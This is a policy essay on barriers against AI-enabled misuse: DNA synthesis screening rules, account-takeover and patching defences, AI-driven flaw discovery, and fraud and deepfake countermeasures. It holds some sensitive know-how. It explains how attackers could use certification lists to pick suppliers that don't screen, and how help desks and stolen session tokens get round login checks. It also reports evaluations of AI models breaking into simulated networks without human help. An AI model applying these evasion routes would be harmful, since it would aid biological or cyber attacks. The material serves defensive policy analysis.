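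Companies are developing software that judges a sequence by what it is predicted to do instead of by what it resembles. Better detection has a limited effect while some suppliers don't screen at all. If screening covers 80% of orders, raising detection from 90% to 97% lowers the chance that a random dangerous order passes from 28% to 22%. Raising coverage to 90% while detection stays at 90% lowers it to 19%. IFP puts coverage first because an attacker who can order from a supplier that doesn't screen doesn't need AI to disguise the sequence.

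### Short fragments and benchtop machines

Researchers can join short pieces of DNA into longer ones, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for than a whole gene. Screening short pieces would also involve more companies, since up to five times as many make them as make gene-length DNA. Some software can already check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. A dangerous sequence split among several suppliers is harder to detect, because each supplier sees only its own part and has no reason to share its customers' orders with a rival.

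In June 2026 the IFP essay called synthetic DNA a choke point, partly because long, accurate DNA was hard to replace. By November its authors considered screening of gene-length orders insufficient on its own, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that many current screening procedures may need further updates because of AI agents. They also say they might one day give screening a lower priority, even though their organisation has committed so much to it.

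Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequences, and any check has to happen inside the machine or through a connection to a screening service. Cryptographic methods allow screening even on machines that are not connected to the internet. Few laboratories have a benchtop synthesiser so far, so building in screening now would be far easier than refitting thousands of machines later. Yet Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

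### The American policy of November 2026

The 2024 framework let suppliers simply declare that they screened orders, and independent tests later showed that some of the suppliers who declared this screened badly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026 as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6.

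The policy requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Orders | Suppliers screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified |
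| Customers | Suppliers verify who they are |
| Reports | Screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Records | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | The machine refuses any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
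| Testing | NIST tests the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them |
| Penalties | Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from new funding for up to five years |

One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to watch what their laboratories buy. The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

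The direct reports to the FBI matter most for the coverage model, because they mean a refused order has a consequence. They could also reveal an attacker who tries several suppliers, which no single supplier would notice. NIST's tests should improve screening at companies that used to vouch for their own screening.

The policy's main limit is that it binds only buyers who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. An attacker outside the research system is even less likely to have a grant to lose. The policy affects such a person only if suppliers screen private customers too, and NTI points out that nothing requires them to.

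*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in Science, describes other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. She also argued that DNA can be altered in many ways without ordering it, so governments should spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

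Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. A future president can also revise the policy without congressional approval.

### Does certification show attackers where to go?

The IFP essay warns governments against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because the list would show attackers which ones to avoid. But NSTM-6 depends on certification, and thousands of laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, so an attacker could probably find out too, even if the government never published a complete list.

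How much the list of certified suppliers helps an attacker depends on which suppliers are not on it. Suppose there are 200 suppliers, and 160 of them screen all their customers and catch 90% of dangerous orders. The attacker knows which suppliers are certified and picks at random from the others.

| Certified suppliers | Suppliers left | Of these, how many screen | Chance that an order passes |
|---|---|---|---|
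| None | 200 | 160 | 28% |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 46% |
| 150 | 50 | 10 | 82% |
| 160 | 40 | None | 100% |

The more completely certification covers the suppliers that screen, the more reliably an attacker can infer that an uncertified supplier doesn't. Reporting doesn't make up for this, because only certified suppliers have to report. If the others don't report refusals, an attacker who avoids 100 certified suppliers has a 95% chance of succeeding within five tries.

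There are reasons to accept this drawback. Certification gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, so the number that do may rise well above 160. IFP describes a German company that started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Self-declared screening gave attackers less information partly because it gave all buyers less, including honest ones. Attackers were also never completely uncertain about which suppliers screen, because the main industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), already requires its members to do so.

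Monrad and colleagues call the policy a big step towards their goals, which include wider coverage and keeping attackers uncertain. These two goals conflict as long as certification is optional. Although attackers could still look abroad, a law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict within the country, because a company left off the list could no longer legally ship without checks.

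### Proposals for binding laws

Some of the companies that would have to comply with a mandatory screening law want one. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked Congress for such a law in a letter that GEN published on 3 June as *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

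The manufacturers have a clear interest in a law, which would stop competitors from saving money by not screening. The AI companies would gain a second obstacle to misuse, after their own models' refusals, at somebody else's expense. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that NSTM-6 likewise places its duties on DNA suppliers and buyers, not necessarily on developers of AI models. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal bad, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules can favour large companies that find compliance easier.

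Two bipartisan bills would extend screening beyond federal grantees. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would create a setting at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The requirement would cover every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains.

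The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) still lists it there. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress.

Mehta and Hopkins list policies in only three places outside the United States, and none yet requires private suppliers to screen orders. Neither China nor Singapore is on the list.

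| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory for all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with audits and fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary since October 2024; the government has since named mandatory screening a priority |
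| New Zealand | The Gene Technology Bill would make screening mandatory | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | Large companies such as BGI and Tsingke screen as members of the IGSC |

China matters most for the 80% target because it has about 33% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. If every supplier outside China screened, coverage would reach only 67%. Reaching 80% would also require about two in five Chinese suppliers to screen.

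American law could reach some foreign suppliers by regulating sales to buyers in the United States. Those buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for everyone who sells to them could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would screen all their customers once they had a system in place, but a company could screen only its American orders and ship the rest unchecked.

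## Barriers against computer intrusion

Most barriers against computer intrusion have to be at the target. An intruder may need only a computer and an internet connection, so there is no seller to ask what a purchase is for, as there is when someone orders a dangerous stretch of DNA. Each attempt costs almost nothing, and the victim can be on another continent. Once one person has written a program that breaks into a system, thousands of others can copy it. Police can make attacks riskier, as they did for a while with booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks.

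Computer intrusion has no physical step, which makes wide coverage harder than with DNA. Defenders have to protect billions of accounts and every computer that runs a flawed program, rather than a few hundred suppliers. The lack of a physical step also helps defenders, because a software company can send the same repair to all its customers at once.

### Stronger login

A thief can copy a password, and many people use the same one on several sites. If the account also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, the thief has to obtain that too or find a way around the login.

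When a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google asks for extra proof, which it calls a challenge. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts from early 2018. Some came from automated programs trying leaked or guessed passwords, some from phishers who had collected passwords in bulk, and 453 from attackers targeting specific people. The table shows the share of attempts that each challenge stopped, with the margin of error where it exceeds 5 percentage points.

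| Challenge | Automated | Bulk phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key (a small device that proves the owner is present) | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 attempts |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Code to a backup email account | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
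| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the place of the last login | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

The questions in the last three rows require only information, which phishers can collect along with the password. The other challenges require something the owner has. Phishers could still trick some owners into passing on a code or approving a prompt, but a security key responds only to the genuine website. The key's perfect score is based on very few cases, so the main reason to trust it is how it works.

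The study counted an attacker as stopped even if they only skipped one challenge to try another. Targeted attackers did this with 43% of phone prompts, and some who succeeded had faced as many as nine challenges. If a text-message code stops 76% of tries and an attacker gets five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.76^5, or 75%. Google limits this by not offering a weaker kind of challenge to someone who has failed a stronger one.

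Honest users also fail login challenges. When Google tested people on devices they normally used, only 35% passed a phone prompt, though they could skip it after five seconds. In ordinary use, more than 97% soon got into their accounts. The questions that were easiest for owners were also among the easiest for phishers, so companies had a reason to keep using weak questions.

In a 2023 Microsoft study of business accounts, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues estimated that attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor between April and September 2022 and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a 99.2% reduction in risk.

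Employers that chose to require a second factor may have been more careful in other ways. Attackers may also have avoided protected accounts, rather than trying and failing, because they could find plenty of unprotected ones. A second result is less open to these objections. Attackers tried the correct password on 7,861 protected accounts, and the second factor kept them out of 98.6% of those accounts. Text-message codes failed about 1.7 times as often as Microsoft's authenticator app.

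More than 99% of the accounts that attackers took over had no second factor. As long as so many accounts lack one, attackers can succeed without learning to get past it.

### Stolen sessions and deceived help desks

These studies describe attackers in 2018 and 2022. Second factors have since become more common, and some skilled groups now bypass the login.

After a user logs in, a website gives their browser or program a token so they don't have to log in again for every page. A thief who steals a valid token can use the account without logging in. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy data that its business customers kept with the software company Salesforce. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. Stronger logins for those organisations' employees would not have stopped the thefts.

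Help desks offer attackers another way around login checks, because they restore access for employees who lose their phones. In April 2025, intruders got into the network of the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating someone, in an attack that also involved a contractor. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit. After this and similar attacks on retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how help desks check identities before resetting passwords.

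Passkeys protect against phishing. A passkey is a secret key that the owner's devices store and never reveal to a website. Like a security key, it works only with the site it was made for, so a fake page receives nothing that would open the real account. Passkeys may also be easier to use. Microsoft, which made new personal accounts passwordless by default in May 2025, reported that 98% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 32% of password logins. But passkeys don't protect an account if a thief steals the token issued after login or a help desk restores access to the wrong person.

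This is displacement to another method, but these cases don't show how much of the reduction in account takeovers it offsets. Microsoft reported in 2025 that more than 97% of the attacks it saw on logins and identities still targeted passwords, mainly by guessing. That figure counts attempts, though, and deceiving one help desk can do far more damage than millions of automated guesses.

Strong login therefore seems to stop low-effort, automated attacks on the accounts it covers, while committed attackers switch to methods that take more effort. Persuading a help desk, for example, takes a person's time, although AI models that can hold a convincing phone conversation might change that. These methods need their own barriers. Google began offering business customers tokens tied to one device in 2025, and a help desk can call employees back on a number it already has.

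### Repairing flaws

Many intruders don't need to log in because they exploit a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets them do something its owner never allowed. Nobody can recall the copies of an attack program that exploits the flaw, but they stop working on any system that installs a repair, usually called a patch.

A patch protects only the systems whose owners have installed it. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry program used that flaw to disrupt more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Publishing a patch can also help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw.

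The outcome depends on a race between installation and attack. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable systems install a patch every h days, and that attacks begin a days after publication. The share of systems still exposed at that point is

2^(−a ÷ h)

| Time for half of the remaining systems to install | Attacks begin after 30 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 89% | 98% |
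| 10 days | 13% | 71% | 93% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 31% | 79% |

If attackers need a month to develop an attack, cutting the time to install a security update from 30 days to 3 nearly removes the exposure. If they need only a day, four in five systems are still vulnerable when the attacks begin, and owners need updates that install themselves within hours. Even immediate installation is too late if attackers find the flaw before the software's maker does.

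Real installation times are closer to the top row. Verizon reported in its 2025 study of breaches that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the exploited flaws it tracked in equipment at the edge of their networks, and that repairs took a median of 32 days. Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. The repair and exploitation times come from different samples, and attackers never exploit most published flaws, but many owners are too slow to repair the ones attackers do use.

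AI models could help both attackers and defenders work faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that models as capable as its Claude Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws. Defenders can also use such models to find flaws that need repair.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it publicly. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

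According to Anthropic, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first weeks, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find two versions before. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, likewise describes an abrupt rise of over 1,000% in the discovery of flaws in some critical software.

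By October, the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of them were of critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners, which Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts at 33.

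Repairs have been much slower, as four different counts show.

| Count | Flaws | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers, May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Open-source findings that had reached maintainers, September | About 2,550 | 202 | 8% |
| Verified flaws from partners and Anthropic, October | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 patches | 7% |
| All open-source findings, including unchecked ones, November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

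The last row looks worst because most of its findings had not yet reached anyone who could repair them. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells information about software flaws. It notes that Anthropic's public ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 repairs.

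The number of repairs is uncertain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck analysis, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. Anthropic has said it may miss repairs that maintainers do not announce. Even 421 would be a small share of the flaws Anthropic has found.

Finding flaws is now easier than checking them. Independent firms and Anthropic staff examined 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated serious, and confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious ones. Garrity found that, among flaws with ratings in the ledger from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's newer scanning service sends findings without human review. Of its 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, curl's maintainers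 rejected 19, rated six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did much better, with business customers using another Anthropic tool and a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access helps most when the organisation that finds a flaw can also repair it.

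The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details that outsiders could check. Anthropic replies that publishing unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. Both points are fair, but without those details outsiders cannot verify the largest number, the partners' 129,000, which comes from the companies involved.

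### Finding the same flaw twice

The value of repairing a flaw depends on whether attackers would have found it. If a program has a limited number of flaws and different searchers tend to find the same ones, each repair leaves attackers with fewer flaws to use. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, an attacker can find another.

There are signs that separate searches are finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, according to VulnCheck. In the long run this helps defenders, because they are removing some of the flaws that attackers could find. For now, it also means that an unrepaired flaw is less likely to stay secret.

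Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadlines for this reason. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after telling the maintainer, down from 90. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. Makers of software that is hard to update, such as programs for critical infrastructure, can agree on a longer timetable.

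A shorter deadline pressures slow maintainers and lets users learn sooner that they are exposed. If the maintainer misses the deadline, attackers also learn about a flaw that nobody can yet patch. The change is worthwhile only if others would probably have found the flaw within those extra 60 days, or if the pressure gets many more flaws fixed.

Attackers may have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks using only two. The repairs may have come in time, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out flaws that are still secret.

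### Separating systems

Some intruders will get in despite strong login checks and prompt software fixes. A company can limit how far they go by putting its payroll system, office laptops and factory controls on separate networks, and by giving each account access only to what its user needs.

Suppose a company has 1,000 computers on a single network, and an intruder who controls one can reach all of them. The company then divides them into ten groups of 100, and the intruder has a 20% chance of crossing from the first group into each of the others. The expected number of computers within reach falls to 100 + 0.2 × 900, or 280, but the harm inside the first group is unchanged.

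Separation also leaves open the connections that people need for their work, and these can fail together. If an intruder takes over an administrator's account that has access to all ten groups, the boundaries between the groups do little to stop the attack.

Another limit is that a service may stop even when the boundary between two networks holds, because the operator can't be sure that it held or can't operate without the systems on the other side. In May 2021, criminals entered the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, through an old account without two-factor authentication. The company found no sign that they had reached the systems that control the pipeline, but it shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

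Cutting a system off from every outside network goes further, because someone then has to physically carry the malicious software in. Stuxnet, a program that became public in 2010, got past this barrier and damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. But that operation is widely attributed to two governments, and few criminals have such resources. Most organisations, though, can't practically disconnect systems that employees and customers use all day.

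### AI models on simulated networks

A network intrusion usually takes many steps, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can complete them all without human help. An attack on its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a multi-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached the test's computing limit, so more computing would probably have helped. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

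A newer version of Claude Mythos followed within weeks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The earlier version finished in 3 of 10, and with so few attempts the difference could be chance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a related OpenAI model, also reached full control of the network in its best attempt.

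The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a test that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the test's ordinary computer systems, so the test did not show what it could do with the industrial equipment. Separation between the two kinds of system may have delayed the earlier version, but AISI did not set out to measure that.

Neither network had active defenders. AISI says they also lacked common defensive software, and that a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

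Defenders could greatly reduce an intruder's success rate. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of an alarm that ended the intrusion, an intruder would get through all of them without an alarm only 19% of the time (0.95^32), and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. This estimate assumes that somebody responds before the next step and that the intruder can't learn to be quieter. Fast AI agents make the first assumption doubtful.

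AISI planned further tests with monitoring, defensive software and people responding during the attack. Meanwhile, the intrusion at Hugging Face showed that AI agents could get into at least one real company with working defences, though one break-in is not enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* gives the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because defenders have to patch every flaw while attackers need only one. If a network has 50 usable flaws and its owner has a 98% chance of repairing each one in time, the chance that all are repaired in time is 0.98^50, or 36%. A model that makes it easy to search for the remaining flaws adds to the attackers' advantage. Evidence of real use is also growing. Bengio and colleagues note in the Safety Report that AI companies have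 found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations.

But one flaw is rarely enough for an attacker. If a network is divided into separate parts and monitored, an intruder has to complete a series of steps, and defenders need to stop only one of them. Defenders can also search their code for flaws before releasing it, when attackers can't see it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Anthropic expects these advantages to make software far safer eventually, though it has a commercial interest in that view. The prediction is most plausible if separate searches tend to find the same flaws and programmers don't add new ones faster than models can find them.

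The two sides disagree less about the next few years. Anthropic itself says new risks arise while AI finds flaws quickly and people repair them slowly. Defenders with early access have limited time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Counting from April 2026, open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. The Consensus therefore asks for research into AI tools that favour defenders and into faster repair, particularly for critical infrastructure.

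The evidence from Glasswing suggests that AI models will help defenders at some organisations and attackers at others. A company that finds and repairs flaws in its own product and updates its customers automatically can become much harder to attack. A hospital with old equipment that nobody updates gets little from the same models, while attackers can use them to find that equipment more easily. If the best-defended companies become safer first, some attacks may shift from them to organisations like that hospital.

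## Barriers against fraud, sexual deepfakes and mass persuasion

Many people misuse AI without breaking into a computer system, so stronger logins and software repairs do little to stop them. A fraudster can talk a hospital's payroll clerk into sending money, a teenager can turn a classmate's public photo into a fake nude, and a propagandist only has to post.

Stopping them from generating the content is also hard. Puri simulated disinformation, voice-clone fraud and deepfake campaigns, and estimated that ten older graphics chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could run any of them. Puri concedes that small models may not yet be good enough for every such campaign. But in experiments he cites, people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows what has to happen after the content is generated.

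| Misuse | Remaining steps | Who could block them |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reach a victim, receive the money, move it out of reach | Phone companies and websites, both banks, card networks, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Sexual deepfake | Publish it or show it to someone | Websites and messaging services |
| Persuasion | Get people to read or listen | Websites and messaging services |

Later barriers have the most opportunities to stop fraud and the fewest to stop mass persuasion. Sexual deepfakes fall in between, because the people who make them often depend on a commercial tool as well as a place to publish.

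### Where spam sellers got paid

Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced the business behind spam by ordering the pills, software and fake watches it advertised. Sellers could easily replace most of what they used. A web address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But customers paid by card, so each seller needed a bank that would accept card payments on its behalf. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Opening an account at another bank took days or weeks.

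McCoy and colleagues (2012) examined what happened when brand owners took advantage of this. An investigator made a test purchase, identified the seller's account and complained to the card network, whose rules forbid banks from serving sellers of counterfeits. The account usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows the result of the researchers' next attempt to buy from a seller that had lost an account, whether or not there had been a complaint.

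| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed pharmacies to other banks but did not stop them from selling. The complaints seem to have worked better against pirated software, where one manufacturer pursued every seller and then every new account the sellers opened. With only 16 software accounts, the difference could be chance, but several sellers also announced that they were closing, and one forum member wrote that the trade was coming to an end.

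Even moving to another bank could be expensive, because the old bank might keep more than $1 million it had held back to cover refunds. Sellers also lost business by trying to detect test purchases. When one pharmacy network began asking new customers for identity documents, one of its marketers complained that only about 10% of his orders went through. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspicious buyers.

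Some sellers who lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, apparently without success. Cryptocurrency is a better substitute now because far more people own it, and scammers can coach a victim through buying some.

### Making banks pay for scams

A scammer who asks for a bank transfer needs an account to receive it. In Britain, the bank holding that account used to have little financial reason to look for scammers among its customers. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. This gives both firms a reason to stop the payment, although the refund takes nothing from the scammer.

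The receiving side had been weaker. Before the rule, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups processed 10% of consumer transfers but received 48% of the fraudulent ones, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026).

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that losses were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This suggests that liability changed the firms' behaviour, although firms with an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The estimate also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, which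 include many investment scams.

Some of the fraud may have moved to transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses from these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole rise, it saved only £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that firms spent on extra controls and administration. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the foreign scams reported in 2025 happened earlier, and domestic fraud might have grown without the rule.

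Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million. They had been growing since early 2023, so the rule can't explain all of the increase. Frontier Economics' domestic total fell even though it already includes many of these payments.

Victims are better protected under the reimbursement rule. PSR (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money that qualified over the first 18 months, but 31% of claims fell outside the rule. Refunds could also make people careless. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, though some told the evaluators that this ground was hard to use. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so its effect on their caution may not have appeared yet.

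British banks have other controls whose separate effects are unclear. Before a transfer, they check whether the name the payer typed matches the account. In *Confirmation of Payee reaches two billion checks*, Pay.UK, which runs the checks, pointed to a 1% fall in these scams in early 2023, but a change that small could have many causes. Since October 2024, banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. A hold helps only if someone uses the time, for example to persuade the customer by phone that the "police officer" who called them was a fraudster.

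Ransomware gangs avoid banks by demanding cryptocurrency, but their victims can still refuse to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates for victims, reported that the share who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, though its clients may not be typical. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Better backups and police action against large gangs probably both contributed. But the gangs named more victims on their websites in 2024 than in earlier years, so lower income had not yet led to fewer attacks.

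### Recognising a known image

Websites can block a sexual image if its fingerprint closely matches one already on a list. To make the fingerprint, software shrinks the image and converts its pattern of light and dark into a string of ones and zeros. In PDQ, a system from Meta, the string has 256 digits. A resized copy may differ from the original in only a few digits, while two unrelated images differ in about 128. PDQ's documentation suggests treating two images as a match if they differ in 31 digits or fewer.

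StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, so they don't have to send the image to anyone. Participating platforms then block uploads that match the fingerprint.

A newly generated image isn't on any list of fingerprints, and the person it shows usually can't add it because they don't know it exists. If somebody generates 50 different fakes, each needs its own fingerprint. Matching can therefore keep a known fake from spreading but can't prevent its first publication. Software that recognises nudity can flag new images, but nothing in an image shows whether the person agreed to it.

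Publishing a sexual deepfake once may be enough to cause the harm, even if it is later removed. If one circulates in a school's group chat for an hour, deleting it the next day doesn't make the classmates forget it. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, defended a ban on the tools that make these images by arguing that removal after the harm is far from enough.

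### Action against "nudify" apps

Apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude depend on other companies to reach customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps these companies and cites an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing all led users to such an app in the first 20 results. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps from their stores, but only after press coverage. General-purpose tools are harder to exclude. After users of xAI's chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people, campaigners criticised the stores for keeping both Grok and the social network X.

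Site operators and advertisers have also faced lawsuits. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly advertised nudify apps on Meta's platforms.

Removing one app may do little if its promoters can switch to another. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 1,543 of 17,386 users in six Reddit communities had mentioned a commercial nudify app. Two-thirds of those 1,543 had also posted a referral link, and most of the ten busiest promoters had links to more than one app. Mentions of one popular app dwindled after its terms of service changed in October 2025, but that does not show that people made fewer fakes.

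The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In the week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, lost a critical service provider and closed.

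*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether these two events reduced activity on three other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts in each site's deepfake sections from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the events, they used a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same course beforehand. Deepfake activity did not fall below that estimate on any site, and it rose on all three.

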